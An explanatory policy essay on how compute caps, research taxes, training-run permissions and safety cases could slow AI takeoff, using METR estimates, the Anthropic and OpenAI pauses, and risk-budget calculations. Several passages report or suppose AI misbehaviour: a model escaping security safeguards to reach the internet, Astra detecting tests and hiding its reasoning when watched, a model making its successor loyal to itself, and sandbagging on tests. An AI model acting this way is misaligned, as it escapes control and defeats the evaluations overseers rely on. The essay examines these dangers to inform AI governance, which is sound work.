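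METR's November assessment of Anthropic provides more direct evidence. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reports. The estimate was about 1.7 before METR included unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It gave little weight to informal Slack polls in which employees claimed the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast.

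METR also had doubts about its own figure. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so progress on messier work may be slower. The earlier pace may also have been unusually low. New methods can speed up progress even without help from AI systems that do research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

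Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of its research progress, and promises much stronger security and monitoring by then. In August it said it did not believe its models had reached that point, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks they now appear to have reached it. On METR's central estimates it is a close call, because if AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level.

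A company can pass this threshold without meeting the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a model that progress can be rapid without meeting that condition, and that the condition can be met before anyone sees progress speed up. Anthropic kept adding people and chips throughout the period METR studied, so its record doesn't show what would happen if both stayed fixed. Freezing a company's staff and research compute for a year would be a much better test.

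Naam makes the main sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, arguing that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He relies partly on OpenAI's records of how often its models finished real research tasks without human help. The models completed 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, but their success rate fell to 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes. Based on benchmarks, he would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to manage tasks of about four hours. He also describes an Anthropic chart in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none entirely by itself.

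Naam's evidence is good reason to doubt that full automation of research has arrived. It is weaker evidence about the pace of research, because METR found that most of the speed-up at Anthropic came from people using AI as an assistant. An assistant that fails often can still save a lot of time if its mistakes are easy to spot. The OpenAI records also end in July. A chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rising from about $150 that month to about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that researchers had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

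It is less clear whether AI can move beyond the easy discoveries. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each in computing costs to speed up the training of a small language model that people had already optimized heavily. METR estimated that human contributors had needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain, The Decoder reports. The AI systems found some improvements for less, but they had almost stopped finding any by the time they had spent a few thousand dollars. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such systems to robots that pick the low-hanging apples. Each new model might reach somewhat higher, which would produce spurts of progress with lulls between them.

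According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to advance in AI research as it has in mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem. But checking a formal proof takes little compute, whereas the only sure way to find out whether a new method works in a large model is to train one. Whether AI research follows the same path therefore depends partly on how well labor can replace chips.

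### Barring AI from research

A ban on AI-run research can remove only the speedup that AI provides. If AI makes research 10% faster, a year's progress would take about 13 months under a ban. On METR's central estimates for Anthropic, a ban would cut the pace from 1.9 times the old rate to about 1.2 times, so a year's progress would take about 19 months. If AI made research ten times as fast, a year's progress would take ten years under a ban. A ban therefore has little effect while AI adds little to research speed, because progress then comes mainly from people and chips, which the ban doesn't restrict. It would gain far more time late in takeoff, unless chips had become the bottleneck by then.

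A strict ban on using AI for AI research would be hard to define. Programmers use AI to fix bugs, search documents and write tests, and the same coding tools work for a customer's website and for a training run. Staff could also use a rival's model or one they had downloaded. Auditors could measure how much a company spends on AI per researcher, but that wouldn't show what the AI had been doing. A milder rule might require a person to understand and approve every change to the code used for frontier training. Human review is already in short supply, and this rule would keep it a bottleneck even after the models' work no longer needed it. The rule's effect would grow with the number of AI workers, unless reviewers started approving changes without reading them.

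### Moving engineers to safety work

Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people from capabilities work to alignment and security reduces *H*, but the effect is probably small. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If a company divides its budget sensibly, losing 1% of its researchers therefore reduces its research effort by about a third of 1%. Moving a tenth of its researchers would reduce research effort by about 3.5%, so a year's progress would take less than two weeks longer. Staff numbers at frontier companies also grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and at that rate a company could make up for a 10% loss in one or two months.

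The averages may understate how much a few people matter. If AI does most of the coding, the scarce people are those who choose experiments and can tell a real improvement from noise, and each of them may direct many AI workers. Moving one of them to safety work would move those AI workers too. This would slow capabilities more than the headcount implies and would also speed up safety research, which a ban on AI would not do.

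### Publishing less or publishing everything

Companies learn from one another, so secrecy slows the followers more than the leader. Anthropic gave this as one reason for redacting METR's report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that revealing what caused the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said the information was commercially sensitive and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In the formula, secrecy makes each company's *A* lower than if everyone shared, and researchers spend time rediscovering what a rival already knows.

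Publishing everything has the opposite direct effect, which could be large. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, progress can be self-sustaining across a field even if it isn't within any single company. Suppose each improvement at a company leads to 0.6 more there. One improvement then leads to 0.6 more, then 0.36, and the chain dies out after about 2.5 improvements, counting the first. If two such companies share everything, each improvement leads to 0.6 more at both companies, or 1.2 in total, and the chain grows. But if half of the second company's improvements duplicate the first's, the total is only 0.9 and the chain dies out again.

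Compulsory publication would still slow progress if it discouraged enough company research to outweigh the gain from sharing. A rule covering only safety research avoids most of this problem, except where a safety technique also makes models more capable.

### Efficiency gains that continue under limits

Most limits on AI development apply to chips, training runs or the use of models, so people can still think of better methods and test many of them on small models. Companies would also have strong commercial reasons to keep doing this. Under a rule that reserved 70% of chips for customers, a company that halved the computing power needed to run its models could serve twice as many customers on those chips. The same discovery would double the number of AI workers it could run on the chips it had left for research.

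Between 2019 and 2026, efficiency gains cut the computing power needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700. If efficiency kept tripling every year under a cap on training runs, a company could gain about 7 points on the Epoch index in 12 months without using more computing power per run. That is nearly half the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The 7-point estimate is probably too high for a company that had also lost chips for experiments, since it would test fewer ideas.

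It may also be too high because many recent methods help large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that efficiency in the first and largest stage of training grew 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, better methods add nothing until training runs get bigger, so progress under a fixed cap would stall while researchers accumulated methods they could use only once larger runs were allowed. But researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because their employers were paying for large runs. If a cap stayed in place for years, they would have good reason to look for methods that suit the runs it allowed.

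## Limits on computing power

Governments could limit computing power by capping training runs, slowing the growth of the chip supply, or capping the total computing power that each company uses for research. These limits would leave companies with different options, so they would change a takeoff by different amounts.

### What each limit leaves free

A moratorium on new data centers or unplanned shortages could slow growth in the chip supply. Either would affect customers as much as research, and would also hold back specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and poses little of the danger from AI. Companies would still choose how to divide their chips, so one that cared most about research could protect it by serving fewer customers.

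A cap on research compute does not limit the compute a company uses to serve its customers. The company also decides how to use its research allowance, and could put nearly all of it into one very large training run.

A cap on the size of single training runs directly affects only a small part of AI research. Final training runs use only about 10% of research compute, according to *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, though this is one estimate for one company in one year. If a cap halved the size of those runs, the company could move the spare 5% of its research compute to experiments. *Keep the Future Human*, a proposal for preventing runaway superintelligence, includes a hard cap on the total computation that goes into a neural network, so a company couldn't avoid the limit by splitting training into several runs. *An international treaty to implement a global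 compute cap* proposes a worldwide ban on AI systems above a set compute threshold.

Researchers have often invented important methods with very little computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that inventing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is about two days of computing on one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Developing FlashAttention, which lets chips run Transformers faster, took about a month of computing on the same chip. A cap of 10²⁷ operations per run would have been 25 million times too high to prevent the invention of the Transformer. But some methods need scale. Models that reason at length wouldn't have worked at the size of GPT-2, however many experiments researchers ran.

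### A tenfold cut in research compute

A modified version of the AI Futures Model estimates that an AI company would progress about 6 times slower if it lost 90% of its research compute during takeoff, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The estimate compares two companies that have just reached the same milestone. One keeps its chips and staff at their current level, while the other permanently loses the compute, with the loss spread evenly over experiments, AI workers and training.

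A tenfold cut in the computing power used for training slows progress less than tenfold, because the company keeps finding better methods. The model measures capability by *C*, the total computing power used to train the company's best AI, weighted by the efficiency of the methods in use at the time. If *T* is the computing power used for training each month and *A* is efficiency, training adds *T* × *A* to *C* every month, so *C* grows at a rate of *T* × *A* ÷ *C*. Cutting *T* tenfold immediately lowers this rate tenfold. But *A* then grows faster than *C*, so the rate partly recovers, until *A* and *C* grow at the same pace.

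Now compare the two companies at the same capability level. If the company with fewer chips is *N* times slower, its methods must be 10/*N* times as efficient as the other company's. Its methods also improve more slowly than the other company's do. It runs a tenth of the experiments, which lowers the rate of improvement by a factor of 10ᵖ, and it has used up more of the easy ideas, which lowers the rate by a further factor of (10/*N*)ᵈ. Here *p* and *d* are the exponents from the formula for research, and experiments are assumed to be the main input. Together these give:

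*N* = 10ᵖ × (10/*N*)ᵈ, so *N* = 10ˣ, where *x* = (*p* + *d*) ÷ (1 + *d*)

When *d* is large, meaning that ideas get harder to find very quickly, *x* approaches 1 and the company's slowdown approaches tenfold. If ideas hardly get harder to find, *x* is close to *p* and the only lasting loss comes from running fewer experiments. A sixfold slowdown corresponds to an *x* of about 0.78 (the base-10 logarithm of 6), which would result, for example, if *p* and *d* were both 0.64.

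The same exponent gives rough estimates for other cuts in research compute. If a company has half its former research compute, progress is about 1.7 times slower (2 to the power of 0.78). The ranges in the table come from the 80% interval, and the last column assumes a takeoff that would last 18 months if research compute stayed constant.

| Cut in research compute | Progress slows by | Range | 18-month takeoff becomes |
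|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 times | 1.5 to 1.9 | 2.6 years |
| 75% | 2.9 times | 2.1 to 3.5 | 4.4 years |
| 90% | 6 times | 3.5 to 8 | 9 years |

The deepest cuts add the most time. Going from a 75% cut to a 90% cut removes only another 15% of the original chips, but it adds more time than the first 75% did.

The exponent may change over such a large range, especially today, when human researchers still do much of the work. If the cut came two years before the Automated Coder, the median slowdown would be about fivefold. The most important unknown is how fast efficiency is improving now. Another unknown is how strongly that improvement depends on experiments, which the AI Futures Project estimated by polling AI researchers.

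The model also treats AI progress as one continuous training run. Companies sometimes have to start over, which would take much longer with a tenth of the chips, so the slowdown could be greater than estimated. But a company might also soften the cut by moving its remaining chips to their most valuable uses, which the estimate doesn't account for.

### Slower growth in computing power

A second estimate is for slower growth in computing power rather than a sudden loss of it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks (measured by how long they take people) that AI completes half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while the computing power that AI companies used for research also grew exponentially. They conclude that if computing power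 grew half as fast, the time horizon would too, doubling about every 14 months.

In this model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by efficiency, and the only input to efficiency research is computing power for experiments. Ideas get harder to find, so efficiency can keep growing at a steady rate only if the number of experiments keeps growing. Slower growth in computing power therefore reduces progress through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments.

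For example, suppose that training compute and experiments both triple every year, and that efficiency triples as a result. Training compute and efficiency together then grow ninefold a year. If computing power grew half as fast, it would multiply by about 1.7 every year. Efficiency growth would also settle at about 1.7 times a year, usually within months. The combined growth would then be threefold a year, so ninefold growth would take two years instead of one.

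Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this theory on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each is a family of models of different sizes built with nearly the same methods, so differences within a family come mostly from training compute. If the theory is right, a given percentage increase in training compute should always raise the time horizon by the same percentage, in either family. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families. This rose to 95% after they adjusted for Meta training its large and small models on the same amount of data.

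This is decent evidence about training, but the sample had only two model families, and the gains flattened somewhat among the largest models. Most time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. The test deliberately compares AI models built with the same methods, so it doesn't test the more disputed half of the theoretical model, the claim that only experiments drive efficiency.

If that claim is true, software alone can't drive a takeoff, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. A company's AI workers couldn't speed up progress unless the company also got more chips, no matter how many workers it had or how good they were.

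The two estimates therefore disagree most about what would happen if a government froze research compute without cutting it. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, each doubling of efficiency would take longer than the last, and growth in the time horizon would fall towards zero. In the AI Futures Model, takeoff would continue because better AI could choose better experiments and so get more from the same chips. The sixfold slowdown is measured against this kind of freeze. A freeze alone would greatly slow takeoff if the model by Whitfill and colleagues is right, but if the AI Futures Model is right, stretching takeoff by years would probably require a deep cut in research compute.

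They also differ on a temporary shock. Suppose a company loses 90% of its chips, but its computing power then goes back to tripling every year. Under the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the company would lose about two years, the time it takes computing power to grow tenfold, and then continue at its old pace.

METR guesses that AI caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. This suggests that AI labor already matters, which is evidence against the stricter assumption. But the AI Futures Model also treats chips for experiments as by far the most important input during takeoff, and in both approaches a company with far fewer chips would progress much more slowly.

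### Will chip growth slow anyway?

Computing power might grow more slowly even without new rules. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that investors wouldn't pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, because the returns were too uncertain. They would pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, see what it earned, then decide on the next. Each expansion would also take longer than the last. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but it takes about half a year to buy tens of thousands, one to two years to build a data center, and four to five years to build an advanced chip factory.

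Epoch estimated that every tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the time between planning an AI project and releasing the model. At the time, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing power, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster by about 2030, but the longer waits would delay it until about 2035.

Whitfill and colleagues forecast AI progress using OpenAI's spending projections, under which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. In their forecast, the slowdown delays AI that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed further because more of the progress towards them comes after growth has slowed.

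Anthropic's $417 billion of rental commitments suggest that investors have been bolder than Epoch expected. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a letter of intent under which OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware, more than 30 times the power of the largest AI supercomputer that Epoch knew of in 2025. These figures do not look like a series of cautious tenfold steps.

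But neither figure shows how many chips are running. Anthropic will pay its rent over many years, whereas Epoch counted the value of the computing power a company has at one time. OpenAI's first gigawatt wasn't due until late 2026, with the rest to follow, which fits Epoch's argument about construction times. Epoch also expected that companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by using a larger share of their chips for training. So the spending in 2026 counts against the claim that investors would hold back, but it is too early to judge whether building would take too long.

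### Minimums for customers and safety research

The AI Futures Project's August proposal would limit research indirectly, by reserving 70% of a company's computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for capabilities. It requires publication because safety and capabilities research overlap so much that a regulator would struggle to separate them, while an auditor needs only to check that the company has published its work. But if companies had to publish everything, they would keep their most advanced code and methods out of the safety experiments, which would make the results less useful for their real systems. The AI Futures Project would therefore start by requiring a minimum of about 5% for safety research and let companies withhold some code, such as any that reveals a model's design. It would raise the minimum towards 25% if the arrangement produced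 more safety progress than capabilities progress. Companies could also meet the requirement by giving computing power to outside safety groups.

In the AI Futures Project's simulation, most of the extra time comes at lower capability levels. The simulation applies the full limits once companies reach the Automated Coder. It assumes that the safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% of the company's chips would, which raises the effective share for capabilities from 5% to 10%.

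*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example in which a company with no limits uses 66% of its computing power to improve capabilities, including 2% that serves customers but also produces training data. Based on the tenfold-cut estimate, reducing that share to 10% would make progress about 4.3 times slower. If the safety research didn't help capabilities at all, the share would fall to 5%, and progress would be about 7.4 times slower.

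The company in this example uses only about a fifth of its computing power to serve customers. If a rule set the minimum at 70%, the company would have to more than triple that share, and might have to cut its prices sharply to find enough demand. Otherwise it would have to leave chips idle to comply.

Larsen and Dean's proposal, which the AI Futures Project published in November, would cap the share of computing power that companies can use to make models more capable. Companies could use the rest for anything else, including customers and safety. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by roughly a year. They don't think this would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up a more lasting policy.

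That estimate seems plausible. By the earlier calculation, a cut from 66% to 15% would slow progress by a factor of about 3.2, so work that would have taken five and a half months would take about a year longer. The delay would be greater if more work remained.

But a cap on the share of computing power a company uses for research gets looser as the company grows. If its total computing power kept growing 2.2-fold a year, 15% of it would, in less than two years, equal what 66% provided at the start. A regulator could avoid this by capping the absolute amount of research compute or by repeatedly lowering the percentage. The AI Futures Project suggests adjusting its own minimums as tests show how fast capabilities are rising.

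The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a conditional version. It would first identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that passed a threshold would have an incentive to move computing power and staff from that research to other work, such as serving customers and building new applications. This avoids most of the drawbacks of a limit if automated research turns out less dangerous than expected, but it depends on noticing in time when a company reaches a threshold.

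### A tax beneath a hard cap

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* combines three limits. A hard cap restricts each company's total research compute for the year. Below the cap, a progressive tax makes each additional block of research compute more expensive, with an exemption for small users. A cap on single training runs stops a company from using its whole allowance at once, and still constrains the company if it hides some of its research.

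The case for using both a tax and a cap comes from environmental economics. A tax works well when harm rises gradually, because the most valuable uses can continue while the least valuable ones stop. But regulators can't be sure how much activity will remain. If a small increase could cause a disaster, a cap is safer because it limits the quantity, though its cost to companies is harder to predict. The essay therefore uses the tax for gradual harms that society needs time to adapt to, and the caps for sudden dangers such as losing control of an AI system.

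The tax has a weakness during takeoff. Suppose renting a research chip costs $20,000 a year. A company's first 100,000 chips are free of tax, the next 100,000 carry a 50% tax, and the 100,000 after that carry a 200% tax. The hard cap is 300,000 chips. For simplicity, assume every extra chip is worth the same to the company.

| Value of one more chip to the company | Research chips it rents | What stops it from renting more |
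|---|---|---|
| $25,000 a year | 100,000 | the next chip costs $30,000 |
| $50,000 a year | 200,000 | the next chip costs $60,000 |
| $100,000 a year | 300,000 | the hard cap |

If better AI made each chip four times as valuable, this company would triple its research compute even if the tax stayed the same. Chips could gain value this way as AI took over research, so the tax would weaken when progress was fastest. The tax would also relieve some of the pressure that builds up under a fixed cap. A regulator could keep raising the rates, but would have to raise them faster than chips rose in value.

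Under this scheme, companies could earn a higher cap with an approved safety case, which would give them a commercial reason to do safety work. But a higher cap would be most valuable during takeoff, so companies would press hardest for approval at the most dangerous time. A uniform cap would also hold back only companies large enough to reach it, so smaller rivals would gain ground.

### Ways round the limits

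A company that expected a limit on computing power could stockpile training data beforehand. It could run its models at full capacity for months, having them solve problems and keeping the best answers, then train on those answers with the smaller research allowance it had under the limit. Computing done before the limit took effect wouldn't count toward it. The company could use the data immediately under a cap, but under a complete pause it would have to wait until training was legal again. Announcing a limit early would make stockpiling easier.

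Serving customers could also produce training data. When a model writes a program for a customer, the company can save the exchange and train its next model on it, so the chips reserved for customers also help improve that model. A company could also arrange for an outside firm to generate data with its models, grade the results and sell them back. The AI Futures Project would ban training on customer data and on any AI-generated data bought from outside. Larsen and Dean would instead count customer work that feeds into training as capabilities compute. The ban is stricter, but it would stop companies from using customer exchanges to correct ordinary faults in their models.

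A company might also get around the limit by dividing itself into several legal entities, each with its own allowance, or by paying another AI company to run the models that do its research. In the other company's records, that work would look like ordinary service to a customer. To prevent both, the tax proposal counts computing power or paid AI use as research if a company controls it and its outputs help the company's research.

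A company could also label research as something else. Auditors can make a rough check by subtracting the chips that serve customers from the company's total, but that won't reveal false customer records. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, companies would log every job on their chips, and AI systems and people would sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. The August proposal was meant to avoid such judgements by requiring publication, so auditors would have a harder task under the newer plan.

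In the longer version of the plan, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest publishing the results every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as not improving capabilities. They concede that their basic method wouldn't withstand companies determined to cheat, but they think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all a company's chips, a company under a 15% cap might really use 21%. Progress would then be about 2.4 times slower instead of 3.2, which is still a substantial slowdown.

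Efficiency gains are the hardest to prevent, since they may involve no cheating. The sixfold estimate allows for better methods that a company would keep finding on its own, but not for those it gets from published papers or from companies that the cap doesn't cover. A company with a tenth of its former chips could apply these outside methods to its own training without running the experiments that produced them.

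## Rules on which models may be trained

A cap on research compute leaves a company free to choose what it trains. A regulator could instead judge training runs one at a time. It might block a run that uses too much computing power, that would probably produce too capable a model, or that the company can't show is safe.

### Grounds for blocking a run

Rules based on computing power are the easiest to apply, because a company knows how much a training run will need before it starts. According to LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, courts and regulators might treat training compute as a proxy for risk even under existing law. But compute becomes a worse proxy as training gets more efficient. If training efficiency keeps tripling every year, a regulator has to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year to keep blocking equally capable models.

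Some gains in capability don't come from bigger training runs. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were building their laws around pretraining just as companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering. A threshold on training compute doesn't include the computing power a model uses after training. It would still cover many of the strongest models, but it could miss a smaller one that reasons for longer.

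A capability threshold avoids this problem but requires a forecast, because the model doesn't exist yet. Suppose a company plans a run with four times the effective computing power of its last one. At 4.5 points per doubling on the Epoch index, the new model should score about 9 points higher. If the rule allows a gain of up to 10 points, the run would be permitted. But if the errors in such forecasts have a standard deviation of 3 points, the model has more than a one-in-three chance of exceeding the limit. A regulator could reduce the error by testing the model partway through training. A company might also train a model to do badly on the tests, though the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could expose this by giving the model extra training on research tasks.

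Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes requiring permission only for training runs that both exceed a compute threshold and aim at dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research or engineering pathogens. This would exempt small developers and large models with harmless purposes. The rule is harder to apply to general-purpose models, because a model that writes software for customers can also write it for AI researchers.

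Requiring a safety case puts the burden of proof on the company. A regulator might permit one company's training run but refuse the same run to a rival with worse security. A company can also earn permission by doing safety work, whereas under a pure capability threshold it can only wait for the threshold to rise.

Under any of these rules, a company whose run is blocked falls behind its rivals. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* proposes putting all frontier companies on one schedule of training, evaluation and approval, and using market access to get them to comply.

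### Anthropic's pretraining delay

Anthropic imposed a rule of this kind on itself in late 2026. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models, and moved the start of pretraining from November to January. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. This is close to a safety-case rule, except that, as Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic alone decides what counts as satisfied.

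The delay lasts at least six weeks, but it may have very little effect on when AI becomes dangerous. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's modelling, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but he expects the delay to matter less than Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would if that period stayed in force throughout takeoff.

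The estimate is so small because Anthropic delayed a training run without stopping research. Its researchers can keep running experiments, and the January run can use whatever they learn. If efficiency triples every year, it rises by about 13% in six weeks, so the later run gets more out of the same chips. The main loss is that researchers get the new model's help six weeks late. If that model would have made research 6% faster, six weeks without it would set research back by about two and a half days. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a six-week delay in training can slow progress by only a few days.

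The same delay would matter more later in takeoff. If each new model made research 50% faster, six weeks without the newest one would set research back by two weeks. The estimate may also be too low because it assumes one continuous training run.

Larsen and Dean offer a useful test for any slowdown measure: it must either take away something that research needs or make companies use it less efficiently. By this test, some of Anthropic's other steps could slow the company more than the delay does. The 100 or more people moving to safety work include some senior technical leaders. Anthropic is also moving research into highly restricted computing clusters, which are probably less convenient to use. It now checks whether major new methods are safe and easy to monitor before using them in training, so it might reject some that would have sped up its work.

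Amodei calls the extra time "very substantial in a race" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of the major Chinese ones. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate of when dangerous AI arrives, since Amodei is describing what Anthropic might lose to competitors. A company can lose a lot of sales by releasing a model six weeks late and still reach the next dangerous capability almost as soon as it would have otherwise.

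The security work may also matter more than the days of delay. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If those fixes prevent someone from stealing the next model, the benefit doesn't depend on how much later the model arrives.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI's August pause affected a later stage of training called reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI stopped this for two weeks on models meant for release, while it made its research environments more secure and monitored more of them. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold, for a few weeks in all according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). The company described this as temporarily slowing "the pace of scaling", so other work presumably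 continued.

Accounts differ on why OpenAI paused. Rodriguez says it did so after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, while Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* presents the pause as a response to the attack on Hugging Face. The law firm says OpenAI also stopped work on Astra for a time.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. How much this slowed OpenAI's research depends on how long the delay lasted and what other work continued.

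There appears to be no public estimate of how either pause affected OpenAI's progress. Stopping all research for two weeks would delay progress by about two weeks, plus any time needed to restart. The two-week halt in August covered only one kind of training on some models, so it probably caused a shorter delay. The hold on the largest run lasted longer, but researchers could use the time to improve the methods for it, as at Anthropic. OpenAI still released Astra in September, but this is weak evidence about the delay because nobody outside the company knows when Astra would otherwise have come out.

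### A budget for risk

The AI Futures Project's August proposals include an example of how much risk of irreversible AI takeover a safety-case rule might allow. In the example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk. Assessors think the rule could reduce this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, each would be allowed a risk of roughly 1% a month.

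Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries a 1% risk, the chance of avoiding the risk in all 54 is 0.99^54, or about 58%, so the total risk is about 42%. The next table applies the same calculation to other cases.

| Length of takeoff | Monthly risk per company | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months, no rule | 2.5% | 75% |
| 18 months | 1% | 42% |
| 30 months | 1% | 60% |
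| 30 months | 0.57% | 40% |

The 1% figure is based on takeoff still lasting 18 months, but a rule that blocked training runs would probably make takeoff longer. If takeoff lasted 30 months and the limit stayed at 1%, the total risk would rise to about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, a regulator would have to lower the limit to about 0.57%.

How hard that is depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from each new step in capability, spreading the same steps over 30 months automatically lowers a 1% monthly risk to about 0.6%, and the total risk barely changes. Any real reduction would have to come from safety work done in the extra time. But if the danger comes from running powerful systems that might escape control in any given month, a longer takeoff means more months of exposure. In the economic model in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, slower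 research gives safety knowledge more time to build up but prolongs exposure at each capability level.

The calculation also treats the companies' risks as independent. If all three used similar methods and would fail together, a 1% monthly risk over 18 months would total only about 17%. The limit could also change over time. The AI Futures Project expects less danger early in takeoff, so a regulator could allow 0.5% a month for the first year and 2% a month for the last six months, and the total would still be about 42%.

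These are very high risks by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project notes that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the disaster would be far worse than a plane crash.

Gan's results suggest that much of the reduction in risk might be possible without blocking any runs. In his model, moving chips from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the risk from 75% at full speed to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, without delaying any capability. The best rule he tested that also cut capabilities research did less than one percentage point better. But his regulator may delay each capability only for a limited time, so the comparison is weak evidence about a slowdown lasting many years. The results also depend on assumptions about how much safety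 research reduces risk, which nobody has measured at anything like this scale.

### The argument for safety cases

The August proposals treat a limit on estimated risk as the best rule, provided a regulator can run it well. Outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the risk from a company's plans over a coming period. The government would average their estimates, giving each assessor the same weight for every company, and require the company to stay below the limit.

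This rule, unlike a fixed cap on research compute, would slow companies most when the danger was greatest, probably late in takeoff. It would also let them go faster when they had good evidence of safety, leaving more time to use capable AI for safety research.

A risk limit also gives companies reasons to do things other than slow down. If staff caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, a compute cap would slow the company's progress but wouldn't require it to stop using that model. Under a risk limit, the company might have to withdraw the model until it fixed the problem. It would also have a reason to keep its models' reasoning readable, pay for better monitoring, and decide in advance who can shut a model down.

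### Why the same group turned against them

In November the AI Futures Project published the opposite recommendation for the present. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to letting companies go at full speed until an assessor finds a particular model unsafe, though not to assessing risk itself.

He first argues that this is like driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should slow down earlier, because the brakes may work less well than expected. Safety cases about using a model also don't cover some dangers. If a company's security is poor, someone could steal its methods and build the dangerous model that the company had agreed not to use.

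Westover also thinks promises to stop later make coordination harder. A company that slows down now visibly gives something up, so others have reason to believe it is serious. A pause that begins whenever an assessor finds a problem could surprise governments and leave too little time to negotiate. If bad behaviour in a test could halt a company's work, the company would have less reason to run difficult tests.

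His most serious objection is that nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Rodriguez recounts that Astra, for example, could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

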